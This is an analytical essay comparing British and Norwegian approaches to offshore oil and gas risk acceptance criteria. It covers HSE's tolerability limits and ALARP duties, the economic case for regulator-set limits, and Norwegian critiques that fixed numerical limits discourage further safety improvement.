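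In 1995 the Health and Safety Commission, HSE's parent body, estimated that the regime had cut average individual risk by about 70 per cent. The Commission was responsible for the regime, and it based the estimate on a sample of figures from operating companies. The estimate is also of calculated risk, which can fall because companies refine their models as well as because they improve their platforms. It is better evidence that the safety cases led to real changes on platforms than of how much they reduced risk.

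### Operators choose criteria in Britain too

British operators can set some of their own risk criteria, although the two systems are often summarised as Norwegian operators setting their own limits and British operators obeying the regulator's. HSE expects each safety case to state the criteria by which the operator judged its risks, and it presents the three regions as "one approach". It describes a risk of 1 in 1,000 a year as the maximum that the offshore industry has typically used, and the figure is the same for old and new installations. An operator can work to a stricter criterion, and can set others for particular purposes, such as deciding which minor risks to leave out of detailed analysis. In that case the operator has to explain the criterion, and HSE warns against dividing a risk into so many parts that each one looks trivial.

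HSE's published limit is legally weaker than one a Norwegian operator sets for itself. In Norway, a company's acceptance criterion becomes part of a legally binding minimum once the company has set it. HSE's figure is guidance, and the British operator's legal duty is to do everything reasonably practicable to reduce risk. The limit shows operators and inspectors the level of risk above which HSE will no longer accept arguments about cost. For major hazard sites on land, HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* requires action above the limit "almost irrespective of cost".

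A published limit helps an inspector who suspects that an operator has calculated its risk figures to suit itself. Each platform has a temporary refuge, where the crew can shelter during a fire or explosion until they can leave. The industry generally considers it intolerable for accidents to disable the refuge more often than about once in 1,000 years. HSE's *Temporary Refuge Impairment Frequency (TRIF) for Normally Unattended Installations (NUI)* reports that some operators of platforms without a permanent crew had multiplied their estimate of this frequency by the share of the year when anyone was on board.

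Suppose accidents would disable a refuge once in 500 years, twice the threshold frequency of once in 1,000 years, and crews are on the platform for a tenth of the year. Multiplying the frequency by that fraction would let the safety case show once in 5,000 years, a fifth of the threshold, for the same refuge. HSE ruled this method out. Time on board matters for the risk to an individual, but the frequency for the refuge must be per calendar year. If the corrected figure is at or near the threshold, inspectors should ask the operator to review the calculation and the design of the refuge. Operators may not recalculate the figure downwards without justification.

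An inspector would have a harder time in Norway, where operators need not justify their criteria. The Norwegian authorities' own limit for safe areas, 1 in 10,000 a year, is nominally ten times stricter than the British threshold for refuges. The actual difference is smaller because the Norwegian limit applies to each kind of load separately, while the British one applies to all causes together.

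In Britain, HSE publishes the outer limit for risk to people, expects a reasoned account of each measure the operator rejects, and can stop a platform from starting up if the account is unconvincing. In Norway the operator sets the limit. Norwegian operators also have a duty to go lower, but as Vinnem observes, they do not have to document the process as British companies do, and Norway has no safety case for Havtil to accept. HSE can set a loose limit if it reads operators' reasons for not reducing risk further, whereas a regulator that does not see those reasons depends more on a tight limit.

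### A limit that rarely bites

Critics of the British approach object that the outer limit is too high to protect anyone. HSE largely accepts that the limit is high. It writes that its upper limits "rarely bite", because it based them on the activities that are hardest to control and on international agreements, and most British industries do much better. In 1999/2000 the death rate for mining and quarrying, a category that included offshore oil and gas, was 1 in 14,564, about a fifteenth of the limit. That comparison makes the offshore industry look somewhat safer than it is, since one year's deaths are a poor measure of the risk from accidents that happen once in several decades.

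The ten process workers in the earlier example have a fatal accident rate of about 23 from major accidents, which gives someone who spends 3,000 hours a year on board an annual risk of death of roughly 1 in 1,450. HSE's limit covers all sources of risk, including ordinary work accidents, but the total could still be under 1 in 1,000. A Norwegian operator with a limit of 10 for the group would have to change the design, whereas the British limit would require a change only if the total exceeded 1 in 1,000. Below that limit, a British operator would have to show that it had adopted every reasonably practicable measure, and HSE expects a more rigorous demonstration as the risk approaches the limit.

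HSE's explanation shows why a single limit for all industries is loose, but not why the offshore industry could not have a tighter one of its own. One defence, which Norway's operators can also use, is that a single limit for a whole shelf must be loose enough for its oldest platforms. The stronger defence is that HSE uses the limit only to exclude extreme cases and relies on the duty to go lower for improvements in safety. But the limit is so loose that if operators meet the duty poorly and inspectors fail to notice, workers on a British platform have little beyond good practice to protect them.

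### Cost as a reason not to act

A weakness of the duty is that an operator can use the cost comparison to argue for doing nothing. The benefit of a measure depends on how much risk it removes and for how long. The fire protection that costs £4 million, for example, prevents 0.04 expected deaths a year. On a platform with 25 years left, it costs £4 million per death prevented, and the operator must install it. On a platform with five years left, it costs £20 million per death prevented, and the operator can call that grossly disproportionate, even though the crew faces the same danger each year. Critics in Norway call the use of such calculations to avoid accepted safety practice "negative ALARP".

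Estimates of rare accidents are also uncertain enough to leave the analyst some choice. If an analyst assumes that fires are five times rarer than they really are, the calculated benefit of fire protection falls by a factor of five. Even with the minimum factor of six, the operator can then refuse any measure that costs more than 1.2 times its true benefit. On the platform with 25 years left, the operator could refuse the £4 million fire protection.

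HSE asks operators to use cost-benefit analysis cautiously, and only to support engineering or qualitative arguments, because it has the same uncertainties as the risk analysis behind it. Inspectors pay particular attention to calculations that operators use to justify leaving out a measure. If engineering judgement or good practice favours the measure, the operator must explain its decision in detail. HSE does not normally accept a standard lower than recognised good practice, so operators can use the calculation only to decide what to do beyond it. An operator that wants to depart from good practice must show that its alternative is likely to be at least as safe, and cannot count a lower cost in the alternative's favour.

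These answers are most persuasive for familiar equipment, where recognised standards exist and an inspector knows what other platforms have installed. New kinds of installation may have no established practice to follow, and their estimates are the least reliable. HSE asks for a systematic assessment in such cases and suggests a factor higher than six for very novel designs, but there is no agreed standard for how much higher, and each operator initially chooses the figure.

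## The case that the authorities should set the limit

Britain shows that a regulator can publish the outer limit. In *Why risk acceptance criteria need to be defined by the authorities*, Abrahamsen and Aven (2012) use economic theory to consider whether Norway's regulator should do so, and conclude that if a country uses risk acceptance criteria at all, its authorities should formulate them. The 2020 review for the Norwegian regulator, which both also worked on, restates this argument and adds an objection to it.

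### The argument from uncompensated harm

The argument rests on expected utility theory, in which a rational decision-maker values each possible outcome, multiplies each value by the outcome's probability, and chooses the option with the highest total. The values are the decision-maker's own. An operator deciding how much to spend on preventing a blowout therefore counts its own losses, such as the wrecked platform, lost production, compensation payments and damage to its reputation.

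An offshore accident also harms people other than the operator. A large spill can ruin a fishing season and foul a coast, and money does not make up for a death. Economists call such harm a negative externality when whoever causes it does not take it into account. The textbook example, which Abrahamsen and colleagues use, is a factory whose pollution makes neighbouring firms less productive and local people ill. Because society bears more kinds of loss than the operator does, the operator may want to spend less on reducing the risk than society would like.

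An operator that weighs safety spending against its own losses will set its risk limit the same way, so the limit will tend to be laxer than the one society would choose. Abrahamsen and Aven conclude that limits companies choose for themselves will not usually be in society's interest. Individual operators may still choose well, and the argument does not show that limits are a good idea.

### A worked example

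In this invented example, an accident would cost the operator 10 billion kroner and society as a whole, including the operator, 40 billion. A safety measure costs 100 million and cuts the yearly probability of the accident by 2 in 10,000 for 25 years, preventing 0.005 expected accidents. Ignoring interest, the measure is worth 0.005 × 10 billion = 50 million to the operator and 0.005 × 40 billion = 200 million to society. Buying it would leave society 100 million better off but the operator 50 million worse off, so the operator would decline.

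Suppose the operator sets its own limit, and the accident has an annual probability of 5 in 10,000 without the measure and 3 in 10,000 with it. A limit of 4 in 10,000 would force the operator to buy the measure and take the expected loss, whereas a limit of 6 in 10,000 would cost it nothing. The operator will therefore choose the higher limit or a similar one.

The argument doesn't depend on these numbers. A company can already adopt every safety measure that pays for itself, so a limit that requires only those measures changes nothing. A stricter limit forces it to adopt measures on which it expects to lose money. Abrahamsen and colleagues therefore expect operators to set the weakest criteria they can. They add that an operator must meet its criterion whatever the cost and cannot fully foresee what meeting it will require, so continually tightening its limits might not be a rational way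 to run its business. They do not conclude that operators are indifferent to safety.

An operator would have no reason to choose a strict limit even if it bore the whole 40 billion loss itself. Its lenient limit would do no harm in that case, because it would buy the measure without being told to. The lenient limit is a problem for society because 30 billion of the loss falls on others.

Companies do sometimes have reasons to bind themselves. Head office may want to control a project manager whose bonus depends on finishing on time, and a numerical limit is a convenient way to do so. Abrahamsen and colleagues describe limits as a way for a principal, such as a company's top management or the state, to steer the decisions of those who act for it. Such a limit can be strict enough to change designs, but head office will still set it where it suits the company. In the example, it would require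 only measures worth more to the operator than they cost, which excludes the measure in question.

The measure costs 100 million and prevents harm worth 200 million, so its cost is not disproportionate, and Section 11 of the Framework Regulations already requires the operator to adopt it, whatever limit the operator has chosen. The authorities need to set the limit here only if operators don't apply Section 11 as written. Abrahamsen and colleagues think operators often don't apply it that way. They write that, in practice, companies use their standard management processes, which weigh a measure's advantages against its disadvantages, while the law puts extra weight on safety.

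### How much of the loss falls on others

The argument holds only if the operator's loss is far enough below society's to change its decisions. In the example, the operator would buy the measure if its own loss exceeded 20 billion, half of society's loss. Several factors could move the operator's loss closer to that figure or further from it.

Reputation is the most obvious. An operator that has had a major accident may find it harder to win new licences, borrow and recruit. If these effects cost it another 11 billion, it would buy the measure even if no limit required it. But the effects are hard to estimate in advance, and a company that thinks a major accident is very unlikely may not try.

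Liability could close the gap entirely if the operator had to pay for all the harm it caused, but no company can pay more than it has. An operator worth 15 billion would lose at most 15 billion, however large the claims, so the measure would be worth only 75 million to it. Insurers and partners in the licence may cover the rest, which gives them a reason to press for the measure if they can see what the operator is doing. Smaller operators can cover less of the harm themselves, and Vinnem reports that most of today's operators on the Norwegian shelf arrived after 2005 and are small or medium-sized European energy companies and investment funds.

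A high tax rate can make an operator more willing to spend on safety if the operator cannot deduct all of its accident losses. Suppose first that the state takes three quarters of the operator's profit and lets it deduct both accident losses and safety spending. The accident then costs the operator 2.5 billion after tax and the state 7.5 billion, which widens the gap between the operator's loss and society's. The measure's cost to the operator falls to 25 million, but its benefit falls in the same proportion, to 12.5 million, so the operator still declines. Now suppose half of the 10 billion loss is of a kind the operator cannot deduct, such as damage to its business in other countries. The accident then costs it 6.25 billion after tax, and the measure is worth about 31 million to it, which is more than the 25 million it costs.

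The operator's attitude to risk also matters. The example treats a loss of 10 billion as a hundred times as bad as a loss of 100 million, but expected utility theory doesn't require this. If losing 10 billion would bankrupt the company, its managers may consider that loss far more than a hundred times as bad and buy the measure. A company large enough to absorb the loss has less reason to buy it.

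These effects would make the operator's loss equal to society's only by coincidence. It therefore seems fairly safe to conclude that society loses more than the operator in accidents that harm people and places outside the company. The size of the difference is much less certain and probably varies a good deal between operators and kinds of accident.

### Stricter limits for the Barents Sea

Vinnem gives an example where society's perspective and the industry's might lead to different limits. He suggests that, from society's point of view, it could make sense to have stricter limits for environmental risk in the Barents Sea, in the far north, than elsewhere on the Norwegian shelf. The industry has not proposed this.

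He thinks stricter limits in the north should also be in the industry's interest. If a serious blowout in the Barents Sea or the northern Norwegian Sea polluted long stretches of coast, he expects politicians could severely restrict the whole industry and perhaps close it down within a few years. This seems at first to weaken the argument from uncompensated harm, since a company could lose its entire Norwegian business.

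However, the closure would hit every company on the shelf, so the operator that caused it would bear only part of the loss. An operator with a twentieth of the shelf's production would bear roughly a twentieth, and the rest would fall on companies that do not set its limit. An externality can thus exist within an industry as well as between the industry and the public. The oil companies could in principle deal with it by agreeing on a common limit for the north through their own association, without involving the state.

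The regulator's annual surveys of risk on the shelf suggest that companies have not reduced environmental risk in the north enough to match the damage a spill could do there. Vinnem reads them as showing that this risk appears no lower in the Norwegian Sea and the Barents Sea than in the North Sea, and perhaps somewhat higher in places. It also has not fallen as clearly over time as the risk to people. He infers that the industry has not grasped how serious a spill could be. He may be right, but the surveys do not show why the risk is as high as it is, and northern conditions could make it harder to reduce risk to the same level. His example shows why society might want a stricter limit there more than it shows that companies' limits have been too lax.

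### Whether the authorities would choose better

Even if operators set poor limits, the state may do the same. Abrahamsen and colleagues expect it to choose a weak limit, because it could not foresee what an ambitious one would require.

Suppose a second, older platform has the same accident risk as the first, 5 in 10,000 a year, but the same reduction would cost 1 billion kroner because the operator would have to rebuild part of the deck. The reduction is still worth only 200 million to society. A common limit of 4 in 10,000 would bring society a net gain of 100 million on the first platform and a net loss of 800 million on the second. A regulator that knows this might choose 6 in 10,000 for both, which is the limit the first operator would have chosen for itself.

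The state's limit, however, would be weak for a different reason from the operator's. The regulator chose it because one figure had to cover two very different kinds of platform. If it learned that new platforms could cheaply achieve a lower risk, it would have a reason to tighten the limit for them, and the operator would not. The regulator can also set a separate limit for each group. The Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *Acceptance criteria in Denmark and the EU*, which compared several countries' rules for hazardous plants on land, found that some countries explicitly applied their limits only to new plants or to new building near old ones. Countries that also applied limits to existing situations had until recently allowed a higher risk there. The Netherlands and France had since moved to the same limits for old and new, with transition periods.

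Regulators also represent society imperfectly. Abrahamsen and colleagues observe that numerical criteria have proved convenient for supervisory authorities in other fields, because they can simply point out that a company has met the criteria. An official who has approved a limit may be reluctant to admit that it was too weak. Uncompensated harm therefore gives the state a better reason than the operator has to choose a strict limit, but it doesn't ensure that the state has the knowledge or willingness to do so.

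### Limits that authorities already set

Vinnem also addresses the more basic question of whether Norwegian authorities may set such limits at all. The Framework Regulations make the licence holders and the operator responsible for keeping risk acceptably low, and the industry has commonly taken this to mean that the authorities can only require companies to define limits. He objects that the authorities' criteria for loads that could disable main safety functions already limit the risk to people indirectly, since the loss of those functions contributes most to accidents with many deaths.

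He also points to the Norwegian Directorate for Civil Protection (DSB), which supervises major-accident hazards at industrial sites outside the petroleum sector. DSB has formulated limits from society's point of view, and Vinnem sees no objection in principle to the petroleum regulator doing the same. Norwegian rail and road projects also work to stated risk limits. DSB's example shows that a Norwegian authority can publish a limit and still hold companies responsible for their plants. Vinnem doesn't compare DSB's figures with those of offshore operators, so the example gives little indication of how strict an offshore limit would be.

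Other European authorities had gone further by the time of the Danish comparison. Those that set numerical limits broadly agreed that a hazardous plant should not expose a member of the public to a yearly risk of death above 1 in a million. Britain applied this figure to new building near an existing plant. The figure is much stricter than the 1 in 10,000 above which HSE calls a risk to the public unacceptable. The Netherlands and Flanders also limited the frequency of accidents that kill many people. Accidents with ten or more deaths had to be rarer than 1 in 100,000 a year in the Netherlands and 1 in 10,000 in Flanders. Both required accidents with ten times as many deaths to be a hundred times rarer.

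The Danish Environmental Protection Agency also shows how an authority can justify such a figure without considering what it would cost any particular plant. Girls aged six to twelve have the lowest death rate of any group in Denmark, slightly under 1 in 10,000 a year from all causes. A plant that adds a risk of 1 in a million raises even that rate by only about 1 per cent, which the agency considers low enough. An operator choosing its own limit has little reason to start from the death rate of the group least likely to die.

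These limits mostly protect the neighbours of a plant. Most countries leave the plant's own employees to occupational safety rules and exclude them from limits on accidents with many deaths. The precedent therefore best fits damage to third parties, one of the four categories in Section 9 of the Management Regulations, and fits the crew of a platform less well. Crew members are paid to be there and have unions, so the operator bears some of the cost of their risk through wages and bargaining, which neighbours cannot use. Britain's limit for workers is the better model for the crew.

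The European rules are even less useful for the Barents Sea. According to the Danish Environmental Protection Agency, none of the countries with numerical limits had set one for environmental damage, and no general method of measuring such damage gave comparable results. Norwegian operators do set environmental criteria, typically as a frequency of spills with defined effects. If the authorities set these criteria instead, they would have to choose one measure for all operators before setting a level.

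### How a Norwegian limit could work

Of the reforms he considers, Vinnem prefers extending the regulations in this direction, and he describes several ways to do it. The regulator could state a numerical limit. It could tie the required level to accident statistics or to the results of its annual risk survey, so that the limit would follow the industry's performance. It could also publish its own limits from society's point of view, as DSB has done, without writing them into the regulations.

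Abrahamsen and colleagues also mention a limit that falls by a fixed percentage each year. If it started at a FAR of 10 and fell by 5 per cent a year, it would be about 6 after ten years. No one had introduced such a limit when they wrote. It would require continued improvement without new decisions, but the regulator would have to judge in advance how fast the industry could improve, and might choose a slow rate for the same reason that it might choose a weak limit.

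Vinnem thinks the simplest route is through the plan for development and operation, which a company must submit before it develops a field. This is the only document in a development that the authorities formally approve, as they only consent to later steps. The operator would have to include its limits, its reasons for them and its principles for revising them during operation. The regulator would make clear beforehand which levels it could accept, and the authorities would not approve a plan with laxer limits.

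Under this compromise, the operator proposes the figure and the authorities decide. This answers much of the objection about knowledge, because each limit would apply to one project whose design the regulator could examine. In the example, the regulator could insist on 4 in 10,000 for the first platform and require no change for the second. Vinnem expects the compromise to make the regulator's demands more predictable and transparent, although he doubts companies would welcome the extra ones.

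The regulator would also have to use its power of approval. Vinnem examined its statements on the plans for two developments and found that they were very brief and did not mention the uncertainties in the chosen concepts. Some of those uncertainties proved significant later in the projects. He acknowledges that the regulator may have raised them privately before the companies submitted their plans. If it did not, an approval requirement could make the operator's own figure official without anyone challenging it.

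Under any of these arrangements, the operator would still carry out the risk analysis and still have an interest in passing the test. An optimistic assumption about how often gas leaks ignite can bring a platform under even a strict limit. The Netherlands dealt with this problem by standardising the calculation, and since January 2008 it has required plants to use a particular software package. Its authorities considered comparable results more important than results that were correct in absolute terms.

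According to the Danish Environmental Protection Agency, the Dutch method uses general failure rates, so installing extra safety equipment does not lower a plant's calculated risk, and the plant has no extra incentive to improve. In Britain, HSE does its own calculations of the risk around onshore plants and can allow for site conditions. That avoids the Dutch problem but requires the regulator to have enough specialists. A Norwegian regulator that set the limit and left the analysis to operators would need to check their assumptions closely, which it should arguably be doing already.

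Vinnem and the 2020 review disagree less than his criticism suggests. He faults the review for treating limits as the industry's business and for concluding that the authorities cannot intervene. But Abrahamsen and colleagues recommend that, if Norway keeps the present system, the regulator should reconsider which criteria to set itself, because society bears losses that companies do not. In one of their intermediate options, the authorities would set criteria for personnel, third parties and the environment as well as for design. Companies could add stricter criteria, but the regulations would not require them to.

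Havtil has taken up the idea as a possibility. In *Use of risk acceptance criteria*, it credits Vinnem's report, which Preventor wrote on its own initiative, with helping to clarify the full range of regulatory approaches. Havtil then commissioned a follow-up, Proactima's *Risikoakseptkriterier* (2023), on the advantages and disadvantages of four approaches. The fourth, as listed in Havtil's *A practical approach to the use of risk acceptance criteria*, is "extended regulatory requirements". Havtil describes Proactima's report as part of the basis for its further follow-up of the criteria.

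## The case that fixed limits hold back improvement and should be dropped

Some Norwegian specialists, including Aven, doubt that a country should use risk acceptance criteria at all. Abrahamsen and Aven argue that if it does, the authorities should set them. *On the use of risk acceptance criteria* (Aven and Vinnem, 2005) describes a way to analyse offshore risk without such criteria. Companies on the Norwegian shelf had by then used upper limits for more than 20 years, and the common view was that a risk analysis was meaningless without them. Aven and Vinnem thought companies would do better to pursue cost-effectiveness, broadly defined, than to comply with a limit fixed in advance. Their approach is closer to British ALARP practice than Norway's was, but does not apply it directly.

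By 2021 Vinnem preferred to extend the limits that the authorities set. Aven remained critical, and the 2020 review he wrote for the regulator with Abrahamsen and others makes the most detailed case against limits. The reviewers object that limits end the search for safer designs, and that a limit on a probability does not account for how little may be known about the risk. They do not recommend abolishing limits, which they say would require much more study.

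### How meeting a limit ends the search

An operator has every reason to set a loose limit. When analysts calculate the risk of a proposed design and find it below that limit, the project team concludes that the risk is acceptable. Finding out whether another design would be safer would take more time and money, and the team can go ahead without doing so.

Suppose the limit is a FAR of 10 and a platform with 100 people always on board has two possible designs. One has a FAR of 4. The other has a FAR of 2 and costs 10 million kroner more. Both pass, so an operator that looks only at the criterion will build the cheaper one. Over thirty years the crew would spend about 26 million hours on board, with about 1.05 expected deaths on the first platform and 0.53 on the second. The safer design would therefore prevent about half a death, at about 19 million kroner per death prevented. If the operator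 valued preventing a death at 30 million, even an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would favour the safer design, but the criterion gives the operator no reason to do one.

The regulator had a similar complaint before it commissioned the review. In its call for tenders, which Abrahamsen and colleagues reproduce, it wrote that many risk analyses aim to compare results with acceptance criteria that are clearly met by a wide margin. Companies largely use the analyses for "trivial" verification rather than to understand their systems, compare alternatives and find improvements. The regulator asked for approaches that would steer companies less than the present one and do less to preserve existing practice. It gave no figures for how common the problem was.

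Limits are also supposed to make decision-makers take risk into account, but the reviewers think they can have the opposite effect. If a company mainly aims to meet a weak minimum, it may pay little attention to risk, because its analysis only confirms what everyone already expected.

A limit can also hide a decision from the manager who is supposed to make it. The reviewers' example concerns risers, the pipes that carry oil or gas between the seabed and the platform. If one leaks and the oil burns on the sea, the fire can spread to the others, so designers must decide whether to add passive fire protection, such as an insulating layer, which works without anyone activating it. Analysts take the leak frequency for one riser from historical data, multiply it by the number of risers, and estimate how often a leak would lead to the loss of a main safety function. Suppose each riser adds 0.15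 in 10,000 to the yearly frequency of that loss. With six risers the total is 0.9 in 10,000, which is below the authorities' limit, so the platform does not get the protection. A seventh riser would raise the total to 1.05 in 10,000, which is above the limit, and the platform would get it.

In effect, the company has adopted a rule that risers need protection only if there are at least seven of them. Abrahamsen and colleagues point out that people outside the specialism often cannot see this rule in the calculations. The manager should decide whether it is acceptable that a fire could cut some of the crew off from the lifeboats, and whether the number of risers is a sensible basis for that decision. In practice, the analysts have decided both through their choice of method and assumptions. The result is not absurd, since more risers do mean more risk and any rule with a cut-off treats some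 very similar cases differently. The more serious problem is that the manager doesn't know the rule. The authorities set the limit used here, so having the state set all the limits would not solve the problem.

The reviewers also suggest that limits may encourage companies to make platforms less robust. When the industry had less experience and could analyse less, it often built in a lot of spare strength. Now that it can calculate more precisely, there is pressure to remove some of that strength, and companies can use risk analyses and acceptance criteria to justify this. The reviewers ask, without answering, whether anyone would build Troll A, a very large concrete gas platform in the North Sea, as robustly today. If they are right, a calculated risk below the limit is not necessarily reassuring, because companies can use the gap as a reason to cut costs until it is gone. A fall in recorded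 accidents would not rule this out, since spare strength matters only in rare events.

### Whether the limit or its use is at fault

Defenders of limits can reply that Norwegian law already forbids an operator to stop at the limit. Under Section 11 of the Framework Regulations, the operator in the example must choose the design with a FAR of 2 because the extra 10 million kroner is not significantly disproportionate to the risk reduction. If it builds the other design because that design meets the limit, it breaches the regulations. The limit did not require the operator to stop there, so on this view the authorities should enforce the duty to reduce risk further and keep the limit.

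Critics know that companies also have a duty to reduce risk below the limit, but they object to where companies and the regulator direct their attention. Abrahamsen and colleagues find that both focus mainly on meeting the criteria, which are mostly trivial to meet, and give too little weight to the understanding of risk that the analyses should provide. This is plausible because a team with a deadline is likely to concentrate on the requirement it can finish. The limit is a number that everyone knows in advance, and a team can show that it has met it, while the duty to go lower has no obvious end point.

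NORSOK Z-013, the industry standard for risk analysis, refers to criteria that contribute to an achievable level of risk. The reviewers infer that Norwegian limits were meant to be strict enough to drive improvement within the range of risk that HSE calls tolerable. In their view this has not worked, and in practice the limits only exclude the worst designs, as Britain's outer limit does.

But British operators also have an outer limit that rarely affects decisions, and they still have to look for further measures and explain why they reject any, so a loose limit does not have to end the search. Aven and Vinnem observed in 2005 that acceptance criteria played a more active part in risk assessment in Norway than in Britain. A loose limit seems to end the search where a company mainly has to show that it meets the limit, which suggests that Norway could correct the problem without abolishing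 limits.

Dropping the limits might not correct this either. The reviewers concede that companies would find risk reduction processes as difficult without acceptance criteria as they do now. Operators could no longer take the easy option of meeting a limit instead of looking for improvements, but removing it would not make reluctant operators look for them.

### How a strict limit can cost safety

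Abrahamsen and colleagues argue that tightening a loose limit, the obvious alternative to abolishing it, can make a platform less safe overall, because money spent on meeting the limit is not available for other measures. In their example, a strict reliability requirement for one safety system is so expensive to meet that it leaves no money for other ways of reducing risk.

Suppose an operator has 100 million kroner to spend on safety beyond what the technical rules prescribe. Meeting its reliability limit for the emergency shutdown system would cost 80 million and prevent 0.2 deaths over the platform's life. Other measures, such as better gas detection and moving the workshop away from the process equipment, would together cost 60 million and prevent two deaths. Without the limit, the operator could take all these other measures and have 40 million left. If it has to meet the limit first,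 it can spend only 20 million on them. Assuming a third of the spending prevents a third of the deaths, the operator then prevents about 0.9 deaths in total instead of two.

This depends on the budget being fixed. If the operator could spend 140 million kroner, it could do everything, and the limit would make the platform safer but at a high price. Section 11 makes no allowance for a fixed budget. The other measures cost 30 million kroner per death prevented, so an operator that valued preventing a death at that amount would have to adopt them, whatever it had already spent on the shutdown system. Real projects do have budgets, however, and managers who have just overspent on one safety system may be less willing to look for others. The reviewers say that limits can cause this, but they do not name a platform where it happened. The possibility is a good reason to be careful about strict limits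 on individual systems, which prevent a designer from trading a small shortfall in one place for a large gain elsewhere. An overall limit on risk to the crew leaves more room for such trades.

Even a limit that costs little extra to meet can push designers towards the wrong solution if the risk model is incomplete. Abrahamsen and colleagues give the example of shut-off valves in a process plant. Gas can leak from each valve, so adding valves raises the calculated leak frequency and brings the platform closer to its limit. But extra valves can also make it simpler to isolate equipment for maintenance, with fewer steps to carry out in the right order. A substantial share of the hydrocarbon leaks on the Norwegian shelf occur during maintenance and testing. Common methods of analysis hardly reflect the benefit of simpler isolation, so a designer trying to stay below a limit may remove valves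 that would have prevented leaks.

Better models could correct this particular error. Without a limit, the analysts would use the same model and might still recommend fewer valves, but a manager who heard the maintenance crew's objection could act on it without having to explain why the platform now exceeded its criterion.

### What a probability leaves out

A FAR depends on what the analysts know as well as on the platform itself. They base it on data that may be more or less relevant and on assumptions that may turn out to be wrong. Abrahamsen and colleagues therefore argue that an upper limit on a probability covers only one aspect of risk, which Norwegian regulations now define to include uncertainty. They suggest that when Norway introduced the criteria, people probably had too much faith in risk as an objective quantity.

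The gap matters most when a design depends on untested equipment. Suppose a platform uses a new type of seal. Analysts calculate a FAR of 4 if the seals age as the supplier expects and a FAR of 30 if they do not. Nobody has operated the seals long enough to know which figure is right. If the analysts accept the supplier's assumption, they report a FAR of 4, and the platform easily meets a limit of 10.

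A careful analyst would include the chance that the supplier is wrong. If that chance is 20 per cent, the expected FAR is 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 30 = 9.2, and the platform passes. If it is 25 per cent, the expected FAR is 10.5, and the platform fails. There is too little experience of the seals to say which percentage is right, so the decision to build depends on a figure that the analysts had little basis for choosing. A manager who sees only "9.2" cannot tell that the result depends so heavily on the seals, or that testing them for a year might be the most useful step.

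The authorities' limit of 1 in 10,000 a year has a similar weakness. It applies to both waves and explosions, but the evidence for the two is quite different. Engineers have long records of waves, although climate change makes these a less reliable guide, while for explosions they have to rely on computer models developed from experiments. The reviewers add that the regulations do not explain how to interpret the probability, and that there has been much debate about what counts as losing a main safety function. Limits are supposed to make decisions transparent, and these ambiguities reduce that benefit.

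Evidence from the Norwegian shelf does not support the view that numerical limits fail because no analysis could have foreseen the accidents. Willy Røed, one of the reviewers, studied the investigation reports on 16 incidents between 2008 and 2015, all those with major accident potential and a public report. In these incidents 53 safety barriers failed to work as intended, all in ways already known to the industry. In 39 cases the people involved had identified the possible failure in their risk assessment and judged the risk low enough to carry on. In the other 14 they had overlooked it or given it no weight, but somebody else in the organisation knew that the barrier was critical.

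The reviewers are cautious about generalising from 16 incidents. They take the study as a sign that the industry's systems are mostly complicated, with many parts whose connections people understand, rather than complex, with parts that interact in ways nobody can predict. That weakens the case against numbers, because analysts can in principle estimate the likelihood of a known kind of failure. But the study also gives little support to limits. In about three quarters of the cases people knew about the danger and accepted it, and in the rest the knowledge did not reach those who needed it. An upper limit on the platform's FAR would hardly have helped with either problem.

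Knowledge may also weaken in future. The reviewers point to internet-connected control systems, process equipment on the seabed, and faster replacement of technology, which means old and new systems must work together. In a 2021 presentation to the regulator, *Fremtidens regelverk uten risikoakseptkriterier?* ("Future regulations without risk acceptance criteria?"), Aven, Abrahamsen and colleagues add autonomous systems and ask how anyone could set performance requirements for systems that learn. Experience from older platforms is less relevant to such equipment, so a limit that works tolerably for today's designs could become less useful.

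### Matching the method to the knowledge

If a number's usefulness depends on the knowledge behind it, the method for deciding whether a platform is safe enough should also depend on that knowledge. Abrahamsen and colleagues therefore sort cases by how strong the knowledge is. In *The regulation of the future without risk acceptance criteria?*, a set of slides from the regulator, Ersdal gives a practical way to sort them, by asking whether different teams of analysts would get the same result. The table combines the sorting with this test.

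| Knowledge | What happens when several teams analyse the risk | Examples | How to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | They get the same result even if they choose their own methods and data | A familiar type of platform in a well-known area, within its design life | Build a recognised solution and check for unusual features |
| Medium | They get the same result only if someone prescribes the methods and data | Developments in new areas, floating wind turbines, autonomous vessels | Use calculations where they help, together with a broad judgement |
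| Weak | They gain insight into the risks and can compare alternatives, but no reliable figure | Prototypes and unproven methods | Add robustness, gather knowledge and argue the case in words |

A numerical limit adds little for standard solutions because earlier analyses have already covered them. The industry's RISP project provides the model for these cases.

For new technology, the reviewers consider purely numerical descriptions of risk, and the limits that go with them, of little help. They give priority to learning more and to making the platform robust, so that it can withstand failures that nobody predicted and recover quickly. For the untried seals, the operator might add a second barrier behind them, place them away from the living quarters and test them before production starts. It could justify all these measures without knowing whether the chance of early ageing was 20 or 25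 per cent.

The reviewers think an upper numerical limit can be defended only in the cases in between, and even there they would not use it alone. They suggest using it as a reference value that determines who makes the decision. A lower-level manager can approve a platform that clearly meets the criterion, but senior management has to decide if the platform fails, or if it passes but little is known about the risk. The platform with a FAR of 9.2 would go to senior management although it is below the limit. This would restore what the reviewers call management review and judgement, in which managers weigh the results against the weaknesses of the analysis and other concerns.

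The scheme depends on categorising each case correctly, and the reviewers admit that complex cases are not always easy to recognise. An operator would also have an interest in calling its platform standard, since standard cases require the least analysis. Ersdal's test is harder to manipulate than a company's own opinion of its knowledge, because a regulator could in principle ask a second team to repeat the work. This would be expensive, and two teams can agree because they share a mistaken assumption.

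Vinnem shares some of the critics' doubts about current practice but does not accept that uncertainty rules out numerical limits. He argues that new systems consist of known components and that designers can widen the margins. The first point fits Røed's study, in which every failed barrier was of a known kind. A new platform mostly has valves, pipes and vessels with long failure records, so analysts usually have some data to work from.

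Wider margins would also address the problem in the seals example. The regulator or the operator could require the platform to meet the limit of 10 on both the expected and the pessimistic assumptions. At a FAR of 30 on the pessimistic assumption, it would fail, and the operator would have to test the seals or change the design. The limit would still be useful, and nobody would have to choose between 20 and 25 per cent.

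It is hard to decide how wide the margin should be. For the seals, the analysts at least knew what might go wrong and how bad it would be. Without that knowledge, they have no pessimistic figure to compare with the limit, and a margin of two or five times is a guess. Known components can also fail in unfamiliar ways when engineers combine them, which is what the reviewers mean by complexity. The strength of Vinnem's answer therefore depends on where the next serious accident is likely to come from. Judging by the 16 incidents, his argument is the stronger one for the platforms operating then. It is less convincing for the remote-controlled and seabed systems that worry the reviewers, because that evidence does not cover them.

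### What would replace the limits

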